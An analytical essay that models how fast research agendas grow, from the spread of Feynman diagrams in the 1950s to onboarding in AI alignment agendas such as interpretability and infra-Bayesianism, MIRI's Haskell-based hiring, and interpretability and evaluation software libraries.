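In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) tried to model this history mathematically. Kaiser was a member of the team, and much of the data came from research for his book, *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005). The team went through the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union page by page and counted the authors who used or discussed the diagrams. Citation searches would not have worked, because early authors often cited Feynman without using his method and later ones used it without citing him. The American and Japanese data cover 1949 to 1954, and the Soviet data 1952 to 1959.

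They then fitted models that epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. In the simplest, called SIR, "susceptible" physicists become adopters as soon as they pick up the idea from another adopter, and some later drop it. The SEI model adds an incubation period, during which someone has met the idea but has not yet published with it. The SEIZ model also includes sceptics, who compete with adopters for the same susceptible people, and repeated contact with adopters can shorten the incubation. Such sceptics included Schwinger's students at Harvard, who made little use of the diagrams, and Lev Landau in Moscow, who allowed no discussion of them in his seminar.

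The SEI model is a close relative of the growth equation. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, its growth rate solves

r + μ = β·ε/(r + μ + ε).

Here β is the number of people each adopter starts on the idea per year, much like s·f. The exit rate μ corresponds to d, and the average incubation time 1/ε corresponds to L. The fraction on the right plays the same role as s·f·e<sup>−rL</sup>, but allows for some people taking longer than others to learn. The best-fitting American values (β = 1.04, ε = 0.257, μ = 0.025) give r ≈ 0.38 and a doubling time of 1.8 years. This agrees with the rough calculation, which suggests the arithmetic is right, but it is not independent evidence because both rely on the same authors.

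The fits also produce R<sub>0</sub>, which for a disease is the number of people one patient infects when everyone else is susceptible. For an idea, it is the number of successors one adopter produces over a career, so it has the same role as s·f/d. The table gives the best-fitting values. Its last row comes from *On the transmission dynamics of knowledge* (Cintron-Arias, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2005), a short note on another fit by the same four researchers.

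| Model | United States | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 12.0 | 49.6 | 5.7 |
| SEI | 37.7 | 150.1 | 53.3 |
| SEIZ | 18.4 | 74.8 | 18.8 |
| Fit in the short note | 13.2 | 11.6 | 15.3 |

Every value is far above one, so the diagrams were unlikely to die out once a few people were using them. The values are otherwise hard to trust. The American estimate triples between the first two models. Japan has by far the highest value in the first three rows and the lowest in the fourth, so even the countries' ranking depends on the fit.

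Most of the instability comes from μ. An adopter who teaches for 40 years will have many more successors than one who teaches for ten, but six years of data are too few to measure how long a career lasts. Bettencourt and colleagues had to set a lower limit on μ of 0.025 a year, or 40 years in the field, and the American fits for SEI and SEIZ landed on that limit. Raising μ to 0.1, as in the illustrative cases above, and keeping the other values from the American SEI fit lowers R<sub>0</sub> from about 38 to 7.5. The large values therefore come partly from assuming that people never forget a useful method or change the subject. But Feynman was working almost entirely on superfluidity by 1953, and Dyson changed direction in the same year.

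The estimates of training time are no firmer. In the SEI model, the incubation period is three to four years in the United States, five to six months in Japan and seven to eight months in the Soviet Union. Bettencourt and colleagues call the Japanese and Soviet figures unexpected, since most authors were graduate students who had trained for a few years before publishing. They prefer the SEIZ model, partly because it fits best. Its average error per American data point is 1.5 authors, compared with 2.8 for SIR. But it has twelve adjustable values for each country, and at least five of the American ones are at or very near the edge of the range they allowed. They also write that few people in any country adopted the diagrams at first contact, although in their American fit 57% of contacts lead straight to adoption.

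The historical evidence is better than the fitted parameters. Practically every adopter in all three countries had already dealt repeatedly with other adopters, and the researchers knew of only one case of a few physicists learning the method well enough from articles or textbooks alone. If repeated contact shortens training, as in the SEIZ model, L depends on a learner's contact with adopters as well as on the toolkit. Someone might learn the same mathematics in a few months in a shared office in Princeton but need several years alone.

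### Six more fields, and computer science

The 2006 follow-up report extended the method to six other subjects: cosmological inflation, cosmic strings, prions, H5N1 influenza, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing. The estimated incubation times ranged from 1.4 to 5 years and R<sub>0</sub> from 1.8 to 64. Contact between an adopter and a susceptible researcher was most effective in inflation and cosmic strings, the two purely theoretical subjects, and least effective in prions and nanotubes, where a newcomer may have to set up a laboratory. Bettencourt and colleagues suggest that mastering a pencil-and-paper technique is easier than running a lab. This counts against the idea that mathematical work is inherently slow to spread.

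The same two theoretical subjects had the smallest initial pools of susceptible people, because each drew on a single narrow specialty. For inflation, the small pool seems to have been the main limit on growth. The total number of authors rose in almost a straight line for more than twenty years, without the usual exponential phase. In the fitted model, everyone likely to take up the subject did so fairly quickly, and after that it grew only as fast as the pool, at about 7% a year. Doubling the contact rate barely changes the curve, so a larger supply of cosmologists would have added far more people than better mentoring.

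Research on cosmic strings and research on inflation used similar toolkits but grew at different rates because inflation looked more likely to be true. Both were theories about how structure formed in the early universe. They recruited from the same specialty, and many authors worked on both. After precise measurements of the cosmic microwave background and distant supernovae favoured inflation, more new authors began working on it, while fewer and fewer took up strings.

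Quantum computing grew very slowly for more than twenty years before it took off, and a growth curve fitted to its first two decades would have predicted that it would stay obscure. So the fact that an alignment agenda has had only a handful of people for a long time is weak evidence that it can never grow.

In five of the six subjects, the model matched the data without repeated contact, which fits poorly with the Feynman story. According to the report, either persistent contact was not essential in those subjects or this kind of model is bad at detecting it. Research on computer science also suggests that ideas can sometimes spread without personal contact. Researchers in Colorado traced how five ideas reached new institutions and found that faculty hiring accounted for a little over a third of the moves, Scientific American reported. Some of the rest will have involved visits, conferences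 or joint projects, so this doesn't show that people learned from papers alone. But computer scientists seem to have depended less on new colleagues than physicists did in 1950, which would favor agendas built on standard machine learning.

### Why such an unfamiliar toolkit spread quickly

In 1948 only one person could use Feynman's diagrams, which made them rarer than infra-Bayesianism is today. The number of users then doubled roughly every two years, faster than in any of the illustrative cases above, so the rarity of a toolkit is not enough to keep a group small.

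The main reason is that the recruits already had nearly everything else they needed. A young theorist arriving in Princeton knew quantum mechanics, understood what the calculations were for and had seen earlier methods fail. Recruits could learn the new part in months, and many users never learned all of it. Fewer than a fifth of the articles used the diagrams for the long, precise calculations that Feynman and Dyson had designed them for, and the postdocs often set homework that asked students only to draw the right diagrams, not to work out the mathematics behind them. An agenda therefore grows more slowly the more its recruits have to learn before they can use its toolkit, and even a completely new toolkit can leave them little to learn. A mathematician who has never studied learning theory would probably have more to learn before using infra-Bayesianism than those physicists did before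 using the diagrams.

The case is not a clean test of the claim, because interest and money were also abundant. The American government was spending more than ten times as much on physics as before the war, and the number of new physics doctorates was growing almost twice as fast as in any other field. The method also had an immediate success when two of Dyson's office-mates, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, used it to calculate the electron's magnetism to six places, in excellent agreement with experiment. No alignment agenda that uses rare mathematics has had a success that outsiders could check so easily.

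The Soviet Union comes closer to a controlled comparison. It was the only country where the number of physicists and government spending on physics were growing about as fast as in the United States, but the Cold War cut off informal contact with American physicists just before Feynman diagrams appeared. Soviet physicists adopted the diagrams later and at first more slowly, and caught up only after 1955, when long visits resumed. Landau's hostility may explain part of the delay, which makes the comparison imperfect. Even so, plentiful money and students did not make up for the lack of people who could teach the method.

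The conversion rate must also have been unusually high. Dyson's trainees went on to university posts in Berkeley, Chicago, Rochester and elsewhere, where teaching graduate students was part of the job. An alignment trainee who learns a rare toolkit and then joins a company to do something else lowers f, even if the new work is useful. To repeat what happened in Princeton, an agenda would need paid positions where its former mentees could take on their own mentees.

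## What a newcomer must learn before contributing

The physicists who took up Feynman diagrams had little left to learn, because they already knew quantum mechanics. A fair comparison between alignment agendas also has to start from what the usual recruit knows. Recruits to mechanistic interpretability usually know some programming and have taken an introductory course in machine learning, while recruits to infra-Bayesianism usually have at least the equivalent of a mathematics degree. Onboarding time is the time a recruit needs to get from that background to original work, plus the time a mentor spends helping them get there.

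### The path into mechanistic interpretability

In September 2025, Neel Nanda published a guide for aspiring interpretability researchers. He tells them to learn the bare minimum and then learn the rest by doing research. He says the first stage, learning the basics, should take no more than a month. In that time, a newcomer writes a small language model from scratch and learns a few techniques well enough to program them. One is activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another to find out which parts affect the answer. Existing software libraries handle much of the engineering.

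One of Nanda's exercises gives an idea of how advanced the material is. The newcomer has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs a small network on them, and subtracts the average internal activity on the sad prompts from the average on the happy ones. Adding this difference to the network's activity while it writes should make its text more cheerful. A second model rates the text, so the newcomer soon knows whether the change worked.

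The second stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. The newcomer doesn't need to choose good problems or publish anything. In the third stage, projects become more ambitious but still run in sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, the newcomer should drop the project unless it looks very promising. On this schedule, a newcomer starts serious research six to eight weeks after opening the guide.

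These are recommended times, and Nanda has not measured how long people take. He reports that newcomers to interpretability often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months of joining his MATS group. But they had to compete for their places, and they meet weekly with an experienced researcher. Nanda writes that he was surprised how much difference a weekly check-in could make. A first paper also comes well before someone is ready to supervise others, so the training lag L must be longer than a few months even for this group.

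Newcomers who learn quickly may still not do useful work. Nanda thinks the field has fads, and that newcomers who have followed it from a distance often work on ideas that experienced people have dropped. His most recent example is small refinements to sparse autoencoders, the main tool of the sparse coding agenda, and he includes some of his own papers in the criticism. Some of that agenda's recent growth may therefore have come from people who joined after experienced researchers had moved on, so headcount alone is not a reliable measure of its progress.

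### The mathematics behind infra-Bayesianism

In March 2022, Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism to a wider audience. The applicant had to be able to understand the mathematics fully, and Demski listed four main subjects:

- measure theory, which defines probabilities for infinite collections of outcomes
- topology, which deals with closeness and limits
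- functional analysis, the study of spaces whose points are functions
- convex analysis, which deals with sets that contain every mixture of their members

The theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, was a bonus, but it is closer to a requirement for someone who wants to do research on the agenda. The *Learning theoretic agenda reading list* has 15 textbooks on mathematics, computer science and AI theory, and six papers on reinforcement learning. Kosoy recommends only particular chapters of most of the books and says she hasn't read all of them cover to cover.

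The basic idea, choosing the action with the best worst case, needs none of this. The bet described earlier uses nothing beyond arithmetic.

The difficulty starts when the agent has to learn from what it observes. Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, give a small example in their 2020 *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An agent watches a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two sets of rules applies, and has no probabilities for them. Under the "copy" rules, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under the "reverse heads" rules, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

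If the agent can't randomise, it has four possible plans. The table gives the average reward for each.

| Plan | Copy | Reverse heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of what the coin shows | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. Suppose it lands heads. The obvious way to update is to condition each set of rules on this result and compare the worst cases again. Either answer now earns 1 under one set of rules and 0 under the other, so the agent is indifferent and can abandon a good plan for no reason, although it had a clear reason to prefer "tails" before the toss.

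To fix this, the agent has to remember what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Kosoy and Appel therefore replace each probability distribution with a pair (m, b). Here m gives the remaining outcomes their original probabilities, without scaling them up to total 1, and b is the average reward from the outcomes that did not happen. If f is the reward from here on, the agent maximises

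min over (m, b) of [m(f) + b],

where m(f) is the sum of each reward times its weight in m. In the example, m gives heads a weight of 0.5 under both sets of rules, while b is 0.5 for "copy" and 0.25 for "reverse heads". Saying "heads" is worth the smaller of 0.5 + 0.5 and 0 + 0.25, which is 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth the smaller of 0 + 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.25, which is 0.5. The agent sticks to its plan.

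Most of the advanced mathematics comes from making this work in general. A learning agent's history can go on forever, and handling that requires measure theory. Different sets can also lead to exactly the same behaviour. For example, adding a mixture of two members to a set never changes the worst case, because the mixture's value lies between theirs. Kosoy and Appel wanted one standard form for each group of sets that behave alike, which requires convex analysis and topology. They then proved a duality theorem, which draws on functional analysis and lets them treat these sets much like ordinary probability distributions.

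The heavier theory also handles problems in which the world responds to the agent's plan. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. Kosoy and Appel model this with many ordinary environments, each with a fixed prediction built in, and give the agent an infinite reward if it does something the prediction ruled out. An imagined adversary, who chooses the worst environment for the agent, will avoid every environment with a wrong prediction, so the agent acts as though the predictor were always right. They called this the Nirvana trick, and a later review of their post describes it as a hack that turned out to follow naturally from a more elegant version of the theory.

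A newcomer might not need all of this. In the replies to Demski's advertisement, Kosoy doubted that a good update rule was strictly necessary and thought that good learning algorithms might matter more in practice. She didn't yet know how general the sets had to be, and her early results on learning used a narrower kind of set than the full theory allows. Part of the effort of learning the framework in 2022 therefore went into generality that some research problems might never use.

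### Attempts to make it easier to learn

Kosoy and Appel warned readers that the 2020 sequence had "the math textbook issue", because each concept builds on earlier ones and nobody could get through it in one sitting. They organised an online group reading, partly to find collaborators.

Demski's advertisement is good evidence that this helped little. He already worked on agent foundations, had carefully read the first three posts and had returned to his notes more than once, but he still wasn't fluent enough to use the ideas in his own work. Several people had told him they had given up on the existing explanations, and he suspected that nearly everyone gave up. Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared the advertisement with a forum for category theorists, remarking that only a few people could currently follow such frameworks.

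Some people gave up despite having the ability. One reader who replied to Demski had a background in mathematics and had once been excited about mathematical work on alignment, but had also given up on the write-ups. This reader said it was hard to tell whether the theory was worth the time without already knowing it. This obstacle is different from not knowing topology, because it comes from a benefit that is uncertain and arrives only after the reader has done most of the work. Someone curious about interpretability, by contrast, can try a small project over a weekend.

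LessWrong, the forum where most of this work appears, has an *Infra-Bayesianism* index that lists at least a dozen further attempts to explain the theory between January 2021 and December 2025. They include podcasts, videos, exercise sheets and a $500 prize for an explanation in the language of game theory. In August 2023 a writer called Lorxus posted a "redistillation" of about 12,000 words. One reader replied that they couldn't follow the original or the new version, because they knew no measure theory and got lost in topology soon after the definition of an open set. When another reader asked for a plain-language version, Lorxus wasn't sure one still made sense, because the foundations had changed so much.

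The next month, *An elementary introduction to infra-Bayesianism* aimed for the level of a high school probability class. It was published "80%-baked", with some exercise answers missing. Volunteers wrote most of these explanations in their spare time, and such work soon goes out of date when a theory keeps changing.

Paid work lasted better. A reply to a question about Demski's advertisement confirmed, without giving details, that it had led to a hire who then produced something. The job was at MIRI, which also commissioned the beginning of Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, so Gelb may have been the person hired. The series came out in five parts between May and December 2025, with most of the proofs in separate posts. Gelb first explains what is wrong with ordinary Bayesian agents and then teaches standard reinforcement learning. The third and fourth parts extend this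 to credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of ordinary probability distributions. The more general objects needed for problems like Newcomb's do not appear until the fifth part.

This order reduces the effort required by letting a reader stop early with something usable. Kosoy and Appel's introduction now carries a notice that its notation is obsolete and that newcomers should read Gelb instead. The first part of that replacement appeared nearly five years after the first post of the original sequence.

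*Announcement learning theory online course* (Gergely Szucs and Kōshin, 2025) offered six weeks of lectures, discussions and problem sets, at four hours a week. The course was for people with the skills of a mathematics major, and covered standard learning theory and only an initial portion of what leads up to infra-Bayesianism. A course that taught everything needed to solve the problems Szucs wrote for a 2024 alignment workshop would have been much longer. The recordings are now online, and Kosoy's *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment* (October 2025) recommended them to people catching up before starting research. At the time, there were no plans to run the course again.

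Nobody seems to have published how long the whole path takes. A mathematician with a relevant doctorate might need a few months, and someone with only a bachelor's degree probably needs years. These are guesses, but Kosoy's hiring standards are consistent with them. Kosoy (2022), in *[Closed] Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, expected applicants for a research job to have already proved original theorems and to work with "minimal or no guidance". The typical candidate would have a doctorate. An applicant with a mathematics degree who was still studying for a master's in computer science learned that the job was for people who could already contribute at a very high level.

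### Who joined

Most entries in LessWrong's index are dated and signed, so the index gives a rough record of who went from learning the theory to working on it. The table leaves out Gelb, whose posts are mainly explanations, and people from other lines of research who posted only once.

| Newcomer | First appearance | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Viktoria Malyasova | April 2022, explaining a theorem about how opinions converge | Research on population games, March 2023 |
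| Gergely Szucs | February 2023, a short project at MATS | A long post on quantum mechanics in the framework, 2024; taught the 2025 course |
| David Matolcsi | February 2023, an exposition and a critical review | An argument that the framework leads to an unwelcome principle, April 2023 |
| Lorxus | August 2023, the redistillation | An entry for a research prize, September 2023 |
| Hannah Gabor | May 2024, a post on bargaining between agents | Comments on drafts of Gelb's series |
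| Marcus Ogren | April 2025, a version of the theory without the principle Matolcsi had criticised | Put the recorded lectures online |

Working on explanations of the theory seems to have led some people into research. Malyasova tested exercises that Appel had written and others had polished, then worked on population games, one of the ten open problems in Kosoy's job advertisement. Lorxus wrote explanations of the theory and then entered a $50,000 competition run by ALTER, an Israeli charity that also offered winners the chance of a research job. But both of them helped write or test the material, and it is much harder to find anyone who joined after only reading it.

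Szucs and Matolcsi came through MATS, which gave them mentors and paid time to learn. Szucs also has a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford and had worked with Kosoy for two years before teaching the course. He is the clearest case of a newcomer who went on to train others, although teaching background material is not quite the same as supervising research. Ogren is Kosoy's spouse and probably did not discover the subject through written explanations. In this small sample, contact with people already working on the agenda did more for recruitment than written explanations did, much as personal contact did more to spread Feynman diagrams.

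Matolcsi's case shows that a good explanation can also put people off. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi (2023) set out to explain the part of the theory he understood best. He asks what an agent can guarantee when the world matches none of its hypotheses, which is the problem infra-Bayesianism is meant to solve and one that ordinary learning theory handles badly. For example, an agent that expects random observations can have a policy of behaving terribly if it ever sees two signals strictly alternate. This policy barely lowers its average performance in the worlds it expects, because none of them is likely to produce the pattern for long. But if the signals do alternate in the real world, the agent fails every time.

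Matolcsi concluded that the guarantees anyone could currently prove for infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak", though the theory might still be a step towards better ones. A reader who reaches this conclusion after a day will be less inclined to spend a year learning the rest. If the doubts are right, that is a good outcome, but it means that making an agenda easier to learn won't always make it larger. Weak results would then limit the agenda's growth, and better teaching would only help newcomers see this sooner.

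### Learning which problems matter

Someone can know all the mathematics an agenda requires without knowing which problems are worth working on. John Wentworth, who leads the work on natural abstractions, trained about a dozen people at MATS in the summer of 2022 and wrote about this second obstacle. In his experience, most newcomers start with one of a few bad ideas. He guessed that about three-quarters of those from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. Those who prefer theory tend to reinvent ways for a machine to infer human goals from behaviour, which is where Wentworth began.

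Wentworth estimated that newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful, though he stressed that he had very little data. He had spent about five years on neighbouring problems beforehand, which he thinks saved him only three or four. Philosophers seemed to him to progress unusually fast, and people absorbed in the technical details of one approach more slowly. A demanding toolkit could therefore also lengthen this period by keeping newcomers busy with details when they might otherwise question the approach.

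The most encouraging figure is Wentworth's estimate that the summer programme saved the median participant about three years. Participants looked for holes in each other's plans, argued in small groups and changed projects often. If the programme shortened the training lag by all three years, from four to one, the doubling time in the earlier illustrative case would fall from 4.3 years to 2.5.

That would be a huge return on one summer, and the evidence for it is weak. Wentworth called the estimate "very tentative and subjective". He compared the participants' project ideas with those he would expect from people three years further on, so he was judging his own students by his own standards. They had also spent two days practising predicting his objections, and a third day doing the same with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. People trained this way would probably propose ideas that Wentworth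 liked even if their judgement had not improved. In reply to a similar worry, Wentworth said that the exercise was designed to keep his views separate from theirs, and that one participant kept disagreeing with him while correctly predicting what he would say.

Researchers also disagree about which ideas are bad. Some critics of Wentworth's post thought that alignment researchers reject ideas too quickly, and that a fast track would teach newcomers to repeat their elders' mistakes. Using AI to help with alignment, the most common bad idea on Wentworth's list, has since become a research topic, and is closely related to weak-to-strong generalization, where a weaker model supervises a stronger one. One commenter on the post had disagreed that such ideas were bad, arguing that each was a whole research topic and not yet a solution.

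Agendas that require a lot of mathematics don't always require newcomers to find their own problems. An infra-Bayesian newcomer has an enormous amount of mathematics to learn, but Kosoy has already chosen the problems and published lists of them. In the wider field of agent foundations, the mathematics can be more familiar, but finding a good question is much of the work. Mechanistic interpretability is easier in both respects, since beginners can extend an existing paper or take a problem from a mentor. Nanda advises them to do that and leave "research taste", his term for the intuitions behind choosing good problems, until later.

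### How quickly a beginner finds out they are wrong

Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly a person gets feedback on them and recommends starting with those that give the fastest feedback. A beginner exploring a network should be making a new plot every few minutes. A beginner who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends it is fine to choose another problem. Over a month of small projects, someone can make dozens of mistakes and find many of them without help. Experiments won't reveal every mistake, and Nanda warns that feeling convinced of a result is very different from its being true. But fast feedback means that a mentor doesn't have to correct every misstep.

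Mathematics gives fast feedback on some things too. A counterexample can refute a conjecture in an afternoon, and a student who gets stuck in a proof usually knows it. A definition takes longer to test. Infra-Bayesianism began when Appel decided to write a short summary of Kosoy's scattered posts on an earlier version of the theory. When the two worked through the details, they discovered that the earlier version didn't really work. They spent five months repairing it and building the new theory. In *Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023), a group at MATS tried to turn another of Kosoy's ideas into a working logical system, but none of the several foundations they tried worked.

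In both cases, the mathematics eventually exposed the problem. A misguided definition can be worse, because it may be consistent and support many correct theorems without helping anyone build a safer AI. No proof will reveal this, and a beginner may not know enough about alignment to notice, so someone more experienced has to point it out, perhaps after months of work. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem, since a sound experiment may answer an unimportant question, but they lose much less time if they drop a project after a two-week sprint.

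Slow feedback therefore lengthens L in the growth equation, because the newcomer makes fewer corrections a year, and lowers s, because more of those corrections have to come from a mentor. The lower s would be more damaging for an agenda with only three people.

The need for mentors may also be easier to reduce. Wentworth gave his trainees little direct feedback on their ideas because he didn't want them to defer to him, and he recommends doing such exercises with peers. He expected most of his programme to work with far more people, except for the days spent predicting his and Yudkowsky's objections. If groups of beginners can find most of the holes in each other's definitions, a theoretical agenda needs fewer mentors than one would expect from its slow feedback. But this requires several beginners who already know the same mathematics.

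## Purpose-built software that restricts hiring and software that spreads

Unfamiliar software can slow newcomers as much as unfamiliar mathematics can. MIRI took this risk between 2017 and 2020, when it wrote much of its research code in a language that few AI researchers know. Researchers in interpretability and evaluations have also written a lot of specialised software, but theirs seems to have made their agendas easier to join.

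### MIRI's engineering programme

At the end of 2017, MIRI (2017) announced that it would try to hire about ten research staff in two years, most of them software engineers. It had previously planned to stop growing at 13 to 17 researchers. It expected engineers who could run experiments to be easier to find than researchers who could work independently. Donors gave its fundraiser $2.5 million, twice the highest target, so money was not the main obstacle to hiring.

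MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), described the research in an update a year later. The engineers would build software to test ideas for a new foundation for AI, one whose workings people could follow. It was meant to replace gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. Until then, MIRI had only known how to speed up its research by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician. The software programme was an attempt to widen the pool of recruits, because MIRI now believed that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could help. It wanted people as good as a "high-end Google programmer", but they didn't need a doctorate, research experience or a background in machine learning.

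MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell. In most popular languages, a program is a series of instructions that change stored values. A Haskell program consists mainly of functions in the mathematical sense, which always give the same output for the same input. If a piece of code does anything else, such as reading a file, the programmer normally has to declare this in its type.

A type is a label for a kind of data, such as a number or a list of numbers. Before a Haskell program can run, another program called a compiler checks that all its types fit together. Type theory is the mathematics of these labels. In some versions, called dependent type theory, a type can include a value. A programmer can then specify that joining a list of m items to a list of n items gives a list of m + n items, and the compiler will reject any code that might lose an item. A type can also state a theorem, and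 any program of that type is then a proof of the theorem.

These tools suited MIRI's aims. Soares wanted to use high-level abstractions to reason coherently about the systems MIRI built, and a Haskell programmer can often work out what a function does without reading the rest of the program. In November 2018, MIRI announced that Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, had joined, and argued that functional programmers (those who work in languages like Haskell) were particularly well suited to its research. Kmett would spend part of his time helping MIRI recruit and the rest developing his own programming language, which MIRI did not consider part of its core research.

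### How many people MIRI hired

In the same month, Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI computer scientist who worked on recruiting, wrote that MIRI would hire dozens of engineers if it could, but would more likely hire about ten over the next year. About a year later, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why only two seemed to have joined. Shlegeris replied that the true number was around five, so his forecast had been off by a factor of two.

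He gave several reasons, only some of which concern software. MIRI's code used "a lot of crazy abstractions", including various Haskell techniques, which helped programmers who understood them and hindered those who had more trouble learning them. The work was also so abstract that small differences in ability led to large differences in output, and he had raised the bar for new hires. MIRI had few managers, so engineers often had to decide for themselves what to work on, and they needed to understand the whole project to do this well. Shlegeris thought that with more managers MIRI might be able to hire engineers who were excellent in other ways. Finally, he had come to prefer internships and trials before full-time offers, which delayed hiring.

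MIRI did not formally require Haskell and hired people who had never used it, but Shlegeris said that learning Haskell and some dependent type theory would improve an applicant's chances. He suggested taking a job as a Haskell programmer in case MIRI later wanted to hire them, though he felt awkward recommending a strategy aimed at a single opportunity. A rare toolkit can therefore shrink the pool of recruits even when people are able to learn it, because they may not want to spend a year on skills that only one employer in the field wants. By contrast, PyTorch, a standard Python library for building neural networks, is useful at most AI organisations.

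MIRI's overall hiring went better than this forecast suggests. By the midpoint of its two-year plan, MIRI had gained only two research staff (MIRI 2018). By the end, it had gained eight, and a ninth was due to start in February 2020, so it had almost met its target of ten (MIRI 2019). The ninth would bring the research team to 20, so the team had about 11 people when the plan began. Growing from 11 to 20 in just over two years is about 32% a year, slightly above the 10–30% that Adam Gleave thought most AI safety organisations could manage.

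Some of the people counted in these numbers are weak evidence of how Haskell affected hiring. Kmett was working on his own language, and Evan Hubinger planned to continue his own line of alignment research. But an unusual language may attract some people. MIRI appealed to programmers who love "hunting for the most appropriate abstractions", and Hubinger had previously designed a functional programming language. MIRI was still hiring mathematicians for agent foundations, at what it called a much slower pace. Both kinds of recruit would have joined the same organisation, so this suggests that the engineering programme was easier to staff than the mathematical one, even though it used Haskell.

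MIRI also spent heavily on recruiting. It found most of its hires through free workshops lasting four and a half days, and ran eight of them in 2019. Its yearly spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to about $6 million in 2019. If MIRI had had less money, the same toolkit might have slowed its hiring more.

We can't tell how much Haskell alone slowed hiring, because MIRI was also keeping most of its research secret. Soares expected the secrecy to make new researchers harder to attract and evaluate. Outsiders couldn't read the code or practise using its abstractions, so they couldn't find out before applying whether they would be good at the work. Shlegeris didn't say how many candidates failed for each reason, and he may have missed his forecast only because it was too optimistic. MIRI's abstractions probably ruled out some otherwise capable programmers, but they did not stop the research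 team from nearly doubling.

MIRI had expected to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. But in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", and that he didn't know whether to blame the implementation, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff left because they were less suited to MIRI's next direction. So the programme ended because of disappointing research, not a shortage of Haskell programmers. Since the code was private, its former engineers also had no outside group where they could easily have continued the work and trained others.

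### Reading and changing a model's activations

When Neel Nanda left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research, he found plenty of open-source software for using and training language models, but very little for examining their internals. In 2022 he released TransformerLens, a Python library that took much of its design from Garcon, Anthropic's own tool.

A short experiment in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) shows what such a library does. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each containing thousands of neurons. Each neuron's activation is a number that depends on the text. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model the prompt "The truth is the" and set the activations of three neurons in one layer to 10 at the last word. This reversed the meaning of the model's output, producing "lie", for example, instead of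 "truth". Researchers can also just read the activations, by saving them at the same point without changing them.

With PyTorch alone, the researcher must write a function that makes the change, attach it to the right part of the model, run the model and detach the function. This takes six lines of code, compared with three in NNsight, the library that the paper introduces. The saving is small for someone who already knows where to attach the function, but a beginner gains more because the library provides the same way of reaching any part of the model. In TransformerLens, one command runs a model and returns its internal activations along with its output. A newcomer can then do Nanda's exercise with happy and sad prompts without first writing code to collect the activations.

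NNsight also helps researchers who don't have powerful computers. By changing one setting, they can run the same experiment on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models running and shares them between users. Without a service like this, a researcher would need about a terabyte of memory on specialised processors to experiment on a model with 530 billion parameters.

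### How widely these libraries have spread

Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who use TransformerLens. Its maintainers list eight pieces of research that used it, but Nanda co-wrote five of them and the list is several years old. The evidence that people are still developing the library is better. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced support for 48 model architectures and about 9,000 models, whereas version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families. Wider support could make the library more useful, but it doesn't show how many people use it.

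Jonah Larson had spent ten years developing business software and learned about interpretability from Bryce Meyer, the library's previous lead maintainer. He began contributing in autumn 2025 and took over as primary maintainer in February 2026. So an ordinary software engineer could take on an important job in the agenda within months, whereas MIRI needed its engineers to understand the whole research project. But maintaining a library differs from doing original research, and Larson's case doesn't show that such engineers go on to mentor researchers.

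Other interpretability software has developed alongside TransformerLens. Its developers moved their code for sparse autoencoders to a specialised library called SAELens. Neuronpedia is a website where researchers can explore the features that sparse autoencoders find. One of its updates included both SAELens and NNsight and announced collaborations with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NDIF (Neuronpedia, 2026).

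The best adoption figures are for Inspect, a Python toolkit for evaluations. The British government's AI Safety Institute released it in May 2024 and invited others to adapt it. Evaluators use it to give a model a series of tasks, score the results and keep detailed logs. By June 2026, the institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), reported more than 240 contributors to the main code and a companion collection of over 200 ready-made evaluations.

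Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave up its own evaluation software after a three-month trial of Inspect, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, has built its platform on Inspect. AISI, Apollo and METR are the only three organisations in McAleese's evaluations category. Someone who learns Inspect at one of them can therefore use and teach it at the other two. This should raise the agenda's conversion rate, since people who change jobs don't have to learn a new toolkit.

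Easy-to-use software can also influence which research people do. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although much better open models had become available. They suspected that engineering difficulties were part of the reason. Nanda designed TransformerLens partly so that people could work on small models in a web browser. This lets more people join the field, but some of them may study small models mainly because they are the easiest to study.

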